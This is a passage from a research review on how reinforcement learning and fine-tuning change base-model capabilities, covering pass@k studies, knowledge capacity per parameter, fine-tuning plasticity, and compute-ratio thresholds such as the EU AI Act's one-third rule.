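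*Scaling Up RL* reports average scores, not results over hundreds of attempts, so its figures show that long training helps a lot but not whether it passed the original model's limit. The original model also wasn't a base model in the usual sense, because it had already been distilled from R1.

### Combining known skills

Combining familiar skills can itself be a new skill. Someone who can reverse a word and shift each letter along the alphabet may still fail to do both in a particular order and then repeat the sequence. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this idea in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the test, its problems nest functions from a set of 24, each of which turns one string of letters into another. The number of nested levels sets the difficulty. Since the functions are artificial,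 researchers can control which combinations a model has seen.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that RL can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has. The newer study supports this conclusion because RL substantially improved accuracy at several depths on combinations that appeared in neither the supervised examples nor the RL problems.

Whether RL can start this process by itself is less clear. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that could already solve single algebra problems and trained them with RL on chains of three to five. If the earlier supervised examples included some two-part chains, RL extended the skill to the longer ones. Without two-part chains in those examples, RL produced no improvement, even though the models had every individual skill they needed. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

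The model's success rate when RL begins may explain much of the difference. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with RL alone on string problems with four levels stayed below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on combined problems brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half the token budget. On an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after RL.

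But a very low starting success rate doesn't always prevent RL from working. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that simulate colliding objects, rewarding only programs that passed every test. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, then the share of complete passes jumped to about 0.7 at around step 200. If training had stopped at step 150, the model would have appeared to have hit a ceiling. The trained model could also combine the skills it had practised, but its scores stayed near zero on tests that required a different kind of solution.

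What RL adds also depends on the choice of practice problems. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate math skills greatly improved each one, often to over 69% accuracy, but helped little on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practicing individual skills didn't teach models to combine them, although practicing combined tasks did improve the individual skills.

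*Composition-RL* (2026) used this on ordinary math problems. It joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second, and then tested models on chains of three:

| Model size | RL on single problems | RL including joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are averages over single attempts, so the model might have been able to solve the chains beforehand if given more tries. But the results show that an experiment that uses RL on ordinary practice problems can greatly underestimate how well the same model would do after practising combinations.

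Even within one task, some combinations are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with shapes they hadn't seen. They learned balanced expressions, which split the work into similar halves, before deep one-sided ones, some of which stayed unreliable throughout training.

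### Agents that look things up

In mathematics, a model writes its whole answer from what it knows, whereas an agent can act, see the result and act again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that this difference changes the effect of RL. They extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to $T$ rounds of interaction. Some questions need several rounds, no matter how many attempts the agent gets. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must look up the director's name before it can search for that person's nationality.

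In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 questions, with a tool for searching ten paragraphs per question. On 100 test questions that required two linked searches, the RL model did slightly worse than the original with one attempt, scoring 33.5% against the original's 36.3%. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the RL model solved 81 questions and the original solved 77. The gap widened as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found.

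The difference is small, however, so the claim that RL took this agent past its starting point rests on very few questions. The RL model solved five questions that the original never did, and the original solved one that the RL model never did. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On a control set of 100 math problems without tools, each model solved three that the other never did.

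A comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. A copy of the original model trained on expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the linked questions. The RL model solved all but one of those, plus nine that the copy missed. Training on the expert solutions had narrowed the copy's behaviour. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original and 46 for the RL model. So RL doesn't always reduce a model's variety the way it did in the math experiments, and keeping that variety could be enough to stop the original from catching up.

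Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reweighting of strategies that the original model already had. Both models stopped benefiting from extra searches after two rounds. The main improvement was in how often the agent turned what it had found into a correct answer. They call the result an expansion of capability, but the cause they describe is close to what this report calls elicitation.

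### A little help from a teacher

When a model never solves the hard problems, one remedy is to give it worked solutions to some of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a three-round procedure for this. In each round, the model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, and the results are used to sort the problems by difficulty. A teacher then provides worked solutions to 20 problems, 10 that the model rarely solves and 10 that it doesn't solve at all. After a short supervised stage on these solutions, RL continues on problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

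The researchers tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on AIME and MATH. Ordinary RL lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. The curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a problem on all 256 attempts, and the trained models could solve 226 of these. They also failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

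Since the worked solutions came from a teacher, this isn't evidence about what RL can do alone. But 60 solutions can't contain much of the mathematics needed for 226 problems, so RL must have built on what the model learned from them.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from better mathematics, because the baseline scores are surprisingly low. One starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 15.2% on MATH. DeepSeek's older distilled model of similar size had scored 55.5% on the same AIME problems. The test set-up probably caused the low scores, perhaps through a limit on answer length or a required format. If so, the model could already solve some of the "unsolvable" problems but couldn't finish its answers or present them correctly, and the curriculum may have taught it how.

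### Where the base model starts

These studies are limited because nobody knows exactly what their models learned in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this limitation by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem required a known number of arithmetic operations, from 2 to 10. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

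They then used RL to train separate copies of the base model, each on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges, and tested them with up to 128 attempts per problem. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy on the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts, whichever range the model had trained on. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised the share solved within 128 attempts, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had been close to zero. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably raise it.

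A simple calculation shows how practice at the edge can carry a model beyond it. Suppose the model gets each operation right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves a 14-step problem about once in 1,300 attempts, often enough for a long run to find some successes, but a 20-step problem only once in 27,000. If practice on the 14-step problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem on 12% of attempts:

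| | 14 steps, 128 attempts | 20 steps, 128 attempts | 20 steps, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% reliable per step | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.004% |
| 90% reliable per step | almost 100% | almost 100% | 12% |

Real models don't make independent errors at a constant rate, but the example shows how RL can greatly improve pass@k by getting its signal from the shorter problems. This doesn't contradict the calculation about absent signals.

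A second experiment tested whether RL could carry a skill into a new setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. RL failed to transfer the skill when problems in the new setting made up none of the pretraining text or only 0.1% of it. When they made up 1%, all of them simple two-step problems, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and the improvement over the least prepared models reached 60 points at 128 attempts. That 1% is roughly 100 million tokens, far more than a handful of demonstrations. The experiment did not test whether adding the same text after pretraining would work as well.

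In the same study, models given next-token training on problems near the edge of their ability, followed by RL, scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than models given RL alone with the same total computation. The *Compositional Self-Improvement* warm-up worked in much the same way. So a base model that gives RL nothing to reinforce may need only a modest amount of other fine-tuning first, and an outsider with the weights can do that training.

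The results with the largest number of attempts fit this account fairly well:

| Study | Model | Task | Attempts | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Quantitative problems | 128 | about −9 points |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | AIME | 256 | −0.2 points |
| *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary RL | Five models, 7B to 8B | AIME and MATH | 256 | −0.5 points |
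| Same study, with teacher solutions | Same models | AIME and MATH | 256 | +9.8 points |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Two linked searches | 64 | +4 points |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | Purpose-built, 0.1B | Longer problems than in pretraining | 128 | up to +42 points |

The first three rows cover competition-style mathematics, which Qwen models see a lot of in pretraining. The base model already solves many of these problems within a few hundred attempts, so RL can add little by this measure. The biggest gain comes from the one study that deliberately kept harder problems out of the pretraining data and then chose RL training problems to target that gap.

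Training length matters less consistently. More steps helped in the NVIDIA run, in the continued run by Du and colleagues and in the collision simulations, but made the trained model narrower in Yue and colleagues' experiment. Those runs also used different problems and put different amounts of effort into keeping the model's attempts varied. A long run on steadily harder problems can do things we shouldn't expect from a long run on problems the model already partly knows how to solve.

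The studies also use "new" in different senses. For Yue and colleagues, a solution is new if the base model doesn't produce it in a few hundred attempts. Zhai and colleagues count only problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts, though they could test only 64. Taken literally, their definition would rule out nearly every gain, because a language model gives almost any answer some probability. In work on combining skills, a reliable new combination counts as new even if its parts are old. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous has more reason to care about this last sense than about Zhai and colleagues' definition, because an attack that used to work once in 27,000 attempts and now works once in eight is effectively new.

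### From small models to the largest ones

The largest model in Yue and colleagues' comparison had 32 billion parameters, and most of the other models discussed here had between 1.5 and 8 billion. None of these studies tests a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with hundreds of attempts per problem both before and after RL.

At any scale, RL gets no signal from problems the model never solves. But a stronger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems, so RL has more to reinforce, and a longer run has more time to move from those problems to harder ones. The stronger model has also been trained on more text, which makes it harder to argue that any particular ability it shows after RL was absent from pretraining. Large developers use RL on long tasks with tools, where the model receives the results of its actions, while the studies that found a limit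 mostly used single answers to math problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might let RL get past the limit they observed.

Cognition's RL on K3 raised its ExploitBench score from about a third to 80%, which shows how large the gains can be at that scale. Without K3's score over many attempts before RL, nobody can tell whether the training drew out abilities the model already had or gradually extended them, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did on a small scale.

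The base model's success rate over many attempts is still informative for a developer. In the math studies, it was far higher than the RL model's success rate on a single attempt. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of AIME problems within 256 attempts, and RL brought its single-attempt score to about 20%. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points for every algorithm they tried. On familiar kinds of problem, pass@256 before RL would therefore have been a safe overestimate of what a user would get from one attempt afterwards. But on the longest problems in the controlled study, it would have been close to zero, which was too low an estimate of what the model could do after RL on slightly shorter problems.

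## What limits does a finished base model carry into any later training?

A finished base model has its own limits, separate from those of the training method (reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reinforce, and distillation needs a good teacher). Some come from the model's size and design, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change. Others come from how long its developer trained it, with what settings and on which text. More training can in principle undo the effects of earlier training, but it can't add parameters to the network.

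### How many facts fit in a model

A network with a fixed number of parameters can store a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit in a 2024 sequel to their work on invented biographies. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 10 million people. They had drawn every detail at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth city chosen from 200 carries $\log_2 200\approx7.6$ bits, and all of a person's details carry 47.6 bits in total.

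They then checked what probability a model gave to each correct detail, ignoring the ordinary words around it. If a detail has $D$ equally likely values and the model gives the right one a probability $p$, the model has stored

$$\log_2 D+\log_2 p\ \text{ bits.}$$

A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/200 is guessing and scores zero. At a probability of one half, it scores 6.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added this up over all the people, included a few bits for each name, and divided by the number of parameters. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store about 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored about 1. The network's design made little difference when training was long enough.

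For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives

$$7\times10^{9}\times2=1.4\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}=1.75\ \text{gigabytes},$$

or an eighth of the space its weights occupy at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less knowledge than that. The figure is an extrapolation, since their largest model was less than a tenth of this size. It also assumes clean data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge.

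Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 3.15 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. They trained small models on 64-token sequences, with each token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every token carried 11 bits and there was no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to encode the sequences. As they added sequences, the saving grew, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the model's size.

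The two estimates differ because they count different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues count everything that helps to reproduce a sequence in order, however useless. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, which their models had to extract from English sentences and connect to a name, and not the grammar and phrasing the models also learned. Their lower figure is therefore the better guide to usable knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data method in a different set-up, with random labels, and got only about 0.8, so no single constant holds for every kind of material.

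None of these figures limits skill directly. A model that has learned how to add doesn't need to store the answers to individual sums. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models begin to learn general patterns once the training data exceeds what they can memorise.

Storage capacity is also unlikely to prevent a model from learning one narrow subject. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks works out to less than 0.7 bits per word. At that density, the 150 million tokens of biology papers used in *Deep Ignorance* would contain about 70 million bits, or 0.5% of what a model of the size used there can hold. Even if scientific papers are ten times denser, they would need only about 5%. The number of exposures may be a tighter constraint, because those models were trained on each paper only twice.

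### When new material displaces old

A model that has used up its capacity can still learn, but only by losing something else. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on English, once with 20 tokens per parameter and once with 17,000. They then fine-tuned both versions on Spanish while penalizing any change in the model's predictions on English text. The lightly trained version improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained version could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. In further tests with a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish.

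With a weak penalty, every model reached the target, but its English got much worse. This matters for open-weight models because someone who wants a single dangerous ability may not care what else the model loses. Capacity limits how much a model can store at once, but it doesn't stop someone from adding any particular subject.

Real models often have spare capacity. Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta had pretrained this model family on up to 9 trillion tokens, or several thousand per parameter. With the penalty, the model learned Verilog and lost almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge. The researchers didn't need Meta's data for this, because text generated by the model itself worked just as well.

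In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of crowding in six open-weight models. They continued pretraining each model on web pages collected after its original training data ended, then tested it with true-or-false questions about recent news. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points for OLMo 2 7B, originally trained on about 600 tokens per parameter, and fell by 1.1 points for Llama 3.2 1B, originally trained on about 9,000. Gains tended to shrink as the number of tokens per parameter rose, but Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, and six models are too few to establish a pattern.

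Their totals also obscure many changes in individual answers. On those news questions, OLMo 2 7B corrected 25.3% of its answers but got another 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes must be due to lucky guesses. On questions about earlier events, five of the six models improved slightly, which Öncel and colleagues attribute to the new data containing many pages that also existed before the cutoff.

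### Pretraining as a head start

A model's history usually helps it to learn, and Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put a value on that help in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some models on Python code alone and others on English text first. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from random weights, to reach the same loss. They call this the effective data transferred:

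$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and $N$ the number of parameters. For the step from English to Python, they fitted $k=19{,}000$, $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$. For a model with 40 million parameters, the formula gives:

| Python used in fine-tuning (characters) | Extra Python that pretraining is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | about 470 |
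| 3 million | 215 million | about 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | about 11 |

These values are rough, and in the first case the measured ratio was nearer 1,000, but there is a clear trend that pretraining adds proportionally less as the amount of new data grows. Pretraining is worth 2.4 times as much Python in a model with ten times the parameters. The fitted value in the first row is also almost four times as high when half the pretraining text is code in other programming languages.

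The formula applies only when the new data is at most a tenth of what a model would need to get close to its best possible loss. When data was plentiful, pretraining left the smallest models worse than models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of their size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. Pretraining did not handicap Codex in this way, since starting from GPT-3 at least sped up its training.

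Hernandez and colleagues had not tuned their training settings for fine-tuning, and they suggest that better settings might remove the problem, or that large models might not have it. Even if ossification persists, it can't create a ceiling for someone with that much data, because they could reset the weights to random values and train the same network from scratch. But a developer who tested only ordinary fine-tuning could mistake ossification for a ceiling.

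### Better base models that fine-tune worse

Longer pretraining normally improves a base model, but it can also make the model a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Its scores were similar to those of a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses here were small.

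In experiments on small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, so at some point the extra damage outweighs what the longer pretraining added. Smaller training steps reduce the damage, but they can prevent the model from learning the new task well.

Much of the damage was to abilities that the fine-tuning was not trying to improve. When Springer and colleagues trained the same models to work with images, scores on the image task kept rising with longer pretraining, while some other abilities declined. They saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but a longer run might have produced it. That model had seen about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500.

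The fragility depends on training settings as well as length. Developers usually reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links this reduction to greater sharpness, meaning that the model's predictions change more when its weights shift slightly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested two remedies on models with 60 million parameters: larger peak steps during pretraining and a training method that favours weights less sensitive to small changes. Both reduced sharpness during fine-tuning. Two released models with similar scores could therefore differ in how well they take further training.

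In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found such differences by varying only the strength of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different strengths, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. They use "plasticity" to mean how well a model adapts to fine-tuning.

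In one group of 1-billion-parameter models, the usual strength of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pretraining, 2.609. Strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both of those models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The base model with the lowest loss was therefore not the best one to fine-tune for these tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same strength was best for both pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning.

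Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay makes a model organise information in a form that is easier to reuse and keeps it from fitting its pretraining text too closely. They caution that in very large models, or models trained for very long, a lower loss may matter more than plasticity. Their later summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), lists finding a measure of plasticity that takes little compute as an open problem. Researchers currently have to fine-tune a model many times to learn how well it takes fine-tuning.

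### Specialist text early or late

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests whether it matters when a model is first trained on specialist text. It comes from DatologyAI, a company that curates training data and so has an interest in developers spending more on that data. The company's researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. The text was either all general or included up to 5% from one of three specialist collections of about 300 million tokens each, repeated as needed. They then fine-tuned every model on the relevant collection, stopping when it no longer improved on unseen text.

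| Collection | Reduction in loss from early exposure | Pretraining tokens needed to match 200 billion of general text | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 114 billion | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion | 23% |

Early exposure to the text helped every time, raising accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH by up to 6 points. But in two of the three subjects, a larger model that first saw the text in fine-tuning outperformed a smaller one that saw it from the start. However, the advantage of early exposure grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

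The paper's explanation is overfitting, or learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. During fine-tuning on specialist text alone, the models began to overfit after about five passes. When the same text was a small part of a general mixture, they could train on it dozens of times and still benefit. Adding 10% or 20% general text to the fine-tuning data slowed the overfitting but didn't close the gap.

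An outsider can't add text to a finished pretraining run, so this is a real effect of a model's history, but better fine-tuning data may reduce it. The models overfitted because they trained repeatedly on the same 300 million tokens, and *Synthetic continued pretraining* shows that rewriting articles can turn a small collection into a much larger and more varied one. DatologyAI's researchers didn't test fine-tuning on data expanded this way. They did find that a small collection of 30 million specialist tokens worked better when mixed into the last tenth of pretraining than when included from the start.

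### Adding parameters, documents or tools

If a model is too small for what someone wants to teach it, they can make it larger. Marek and colleagues list expanding the network among the classical remedies for forgetting. An engineer might insert new layers that at first leave the model's output unchanged, then train them on the new material. At 2 bits per parameter, each additional billion parameters would hold another 250 megabytes of facts. LoRA adapters don't add this capacity, because merging them leaves the network the same size.

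Extra storage doesn't have to make a model much slower. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Kimi K2.5, contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less information per parameter than ordinary models, while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time. They trained those models from scratch, so the result doesn't show how well experts added to a finished model would learn.

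Looking facts up is usually easier than storing them. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish-language security model with only 42 million parameters, which could hold about 10 megabytes of facts at 2 bits per parameter. It can't memorise the public database of known software flaws, so its developers trained it to query the database. *T1* (2025) proves a related result for checking sums. Under its assumptions, a model without a calculator must memorise a great deal about its training examples to be almost always right, but a model with a calculator need not memorise anything about them. Tools help only with what someone has already written down or a program can compute, and the model must still be able to write a suitable query and interpret the result.

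Giving a base model documents or tools doesn't change its weights, so it is still the same model. Its ceiling is higher only because it can use more resources. An enlarged model is a different network, so if it stores more than the original could, that doesn't refute a limit based on the original's size.

A developer deciding whether to release a model, however, should also consider enlarged versions of it. The comparison with random starting weights works here too. If the enlarged network performs as well when trained from random weights on the same budget, the release gave the outsider little that they couldn't have built anyway.

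## Is the ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute a good test?

Enough further training can replace whatever a base model learned in pretraining. If there is a threshold below which it can't, the compute ratio, fine-tuning compute divided by pretraining compute, is a simple way to express it. The simplest version of the idea is that fine-tuning below a certain ratio can only elicit abilities the base model already has, while fine-tuning above it in effect creates a new model. A regulator who accepted this could classify a modified model from the compute used in the two training runs, without testing the model. The European Union uses a version of the idea to decide who is responsible for a modified model.

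### The one-third rule in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting its training and respecting copyright. The Act accepts that someone can fine-tune an existing model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when that happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a figure. An outside company normally becomes the provider of a modified model when

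$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}>\frac13,$$

where both quantities are training compute in FLOP. The denominator includes any fine-tuning by the original developer, so this is a close relative of the compute ratio and not quite the same thing. The European Commission calls the figure an indicative criterion. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means its potential for harm on a large scale.

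If a company doesn't know how much computation went into the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the threshold for that model's class. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$. The fallback limit is therefore about $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and $3.3\times10^{24}$ for one with systemic risk. Most models in either class used more than the minimum, so a company that lacks the original figure usually faces a stricter limit than one that has it.

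The two fallbacks differ greatly. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor turned into Composer 2, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Had Cursor been unable to estimate K2.5's training compute, it would have reached the fallback after training on about 170 billion tokens if K2.5 counted as an ordinary model, or about 17 trillion if it counted as one with systemic risk.

When fine-tuning an ordinary model exceeds the compute threshold, the new provider only has to document its own changes and training data and have a copyright policy for that data. For a model with systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full set of duties, including testing the modified model for dangerous abilities and notifying the Commission.

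The Commission expects a modification of this size to involve a lot of new data and change the model significantly. For models with systemic risk, it also says the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effect of smaller modifications, which is a strong assumption given how much some small fine-tuning runs have achieved.

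The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. Dividing fine-tuning compute by pretraining compute cancels the number of parameters, so the rule mostly compares token counts. The same fine-tuning run can therefore be above or below the limit, depending on how much data the base model was pretrained on. Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens comes to 35% for a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, but less than 5% for a model of the same size pretrained on 15 trillion.

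The rule also treats each outside company separately. Read literally, it would let three companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they received, without any of them becoming a provider. The final model would have had $1.3^3\approx2.2$ times the original compute. Under the guidelines, the original developer's own later training never creates a new model, but it does count towards the existing model's total compute.

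Few companies were ever likely to cross the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as high and applicable only in exceptional circumstances, and according to the guidelines, few modifications may meet it so far. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of that summer's amendments and guidance, mentions no change to the one-third rule.

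### California's absolute figure

California's legislature passed a bill that used a fixed amount of fine-tuning compute instead of a ratio, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million.

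The fixed amount is 30% of the pretraining compute for a model just above the main threshold, which is close to the European figure, but 3% for a model pretrained with ten times as much. A fixed amount therefore becomes stricter, relative to pretraining, as base models grow. It also has a gap at the lower end. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as not covering fine-tuning at all if the starting model was below $10^{26}$, so a company could have started just under the threshold and nearly doubled the training compute without coming into scope.

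### Where the 15% figure comes from

The guidelines cite no experiment in support of the one-third cut-off. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower one, 15%, and showed their calculation. They had in mind a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They wanted to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that a company might pass off as fine-tuning to stay below a legal threshold, so they set the cut-off at the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference.

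To find that amount, they used results that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, which show how a model's next-token loss falls as training computation $C$ grows. They took the loss to be proportional to $C^{-0.15}$ and its random variation to be about 1%. To be 95% sure that an improvement is real, one would then need the loss to fall by about 2%. The extra computation required is

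$$0.98^{-1/0.15}-1\approx14.4\%,$$

which they rounded up to 15%.

This calculation is about pretraining and uses no fine-tuning runs. It estimates how much more training of the same general kind it takes to noticeably change the average loss. The cut-off also depends on how noisy the measurement is. With a random variation of 0.5% instead of 1%, it is about 7%, and with 2% it is about 31%. A more precise test would therefore lower the cut-off even if fine-tuning affected models in the same way.

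Average loss is a poor guide to a particular ability, because a model could go from knowing almost nothing about a narrow subject to knowing it well while its loss on general text hardly changed. Pistillo and Villalobos show this with a chart of three families of fine-tuned models whose test scores rose after relatively little fine-tuning. They accept that fine-tuning can have large effects on narrow tasks, and intend their cut-off to detect new general capabilities.

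The formula also casts doubt on the idea that a high ratio produces a new model. Increasing the original compute by a third would lower the loss by only about 4%. If a company used all of that extra compute to train on more of the same general text, it could end up with a model much like the one it started with.

Their proposal would improve on the European rule in one way, by counting all the fine-tuning a model has received, whether in one run or several. It would therefore cover a chain of companies that each stay below the limit.

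### Large gains from small amounts of compute

Two years before the guidelines, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed methods for improving a finished model. They wanted to compare gains on very different tests, so they converted each gain into training compute. Suppose a model trained with computation $C$ reaches a certain score after an improvement. If a similar model without the improvement would need computation $C'$ to reach that score, then the compute-equivalent gain is

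$$\mathrm{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the improvement was worth as much, on that test, as five times the original training. Here are some of their estimates:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | 0 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% |
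| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.31% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific and mathematical text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% |

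Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and most of the methods had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues note that methods with larger gains tended to use more compute, either in fine-tuning or in running the model afterwards. But the table shows only a loose link between gain and fine-tuning compute. Learning to use tools took a twenty-fifth as much compute as learning from a larger model's explanations and gave a bigger gain on the tests it suited.

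Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and don't put much confidence in any single estimate. Many are lower bounds from comparisons between published models. For example, Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters but beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain is at least 20. Only the smaller model had a calculator in that comparison. The gains are also specific to the tests, whereas more pretraining tends to improve a model at almost everything.

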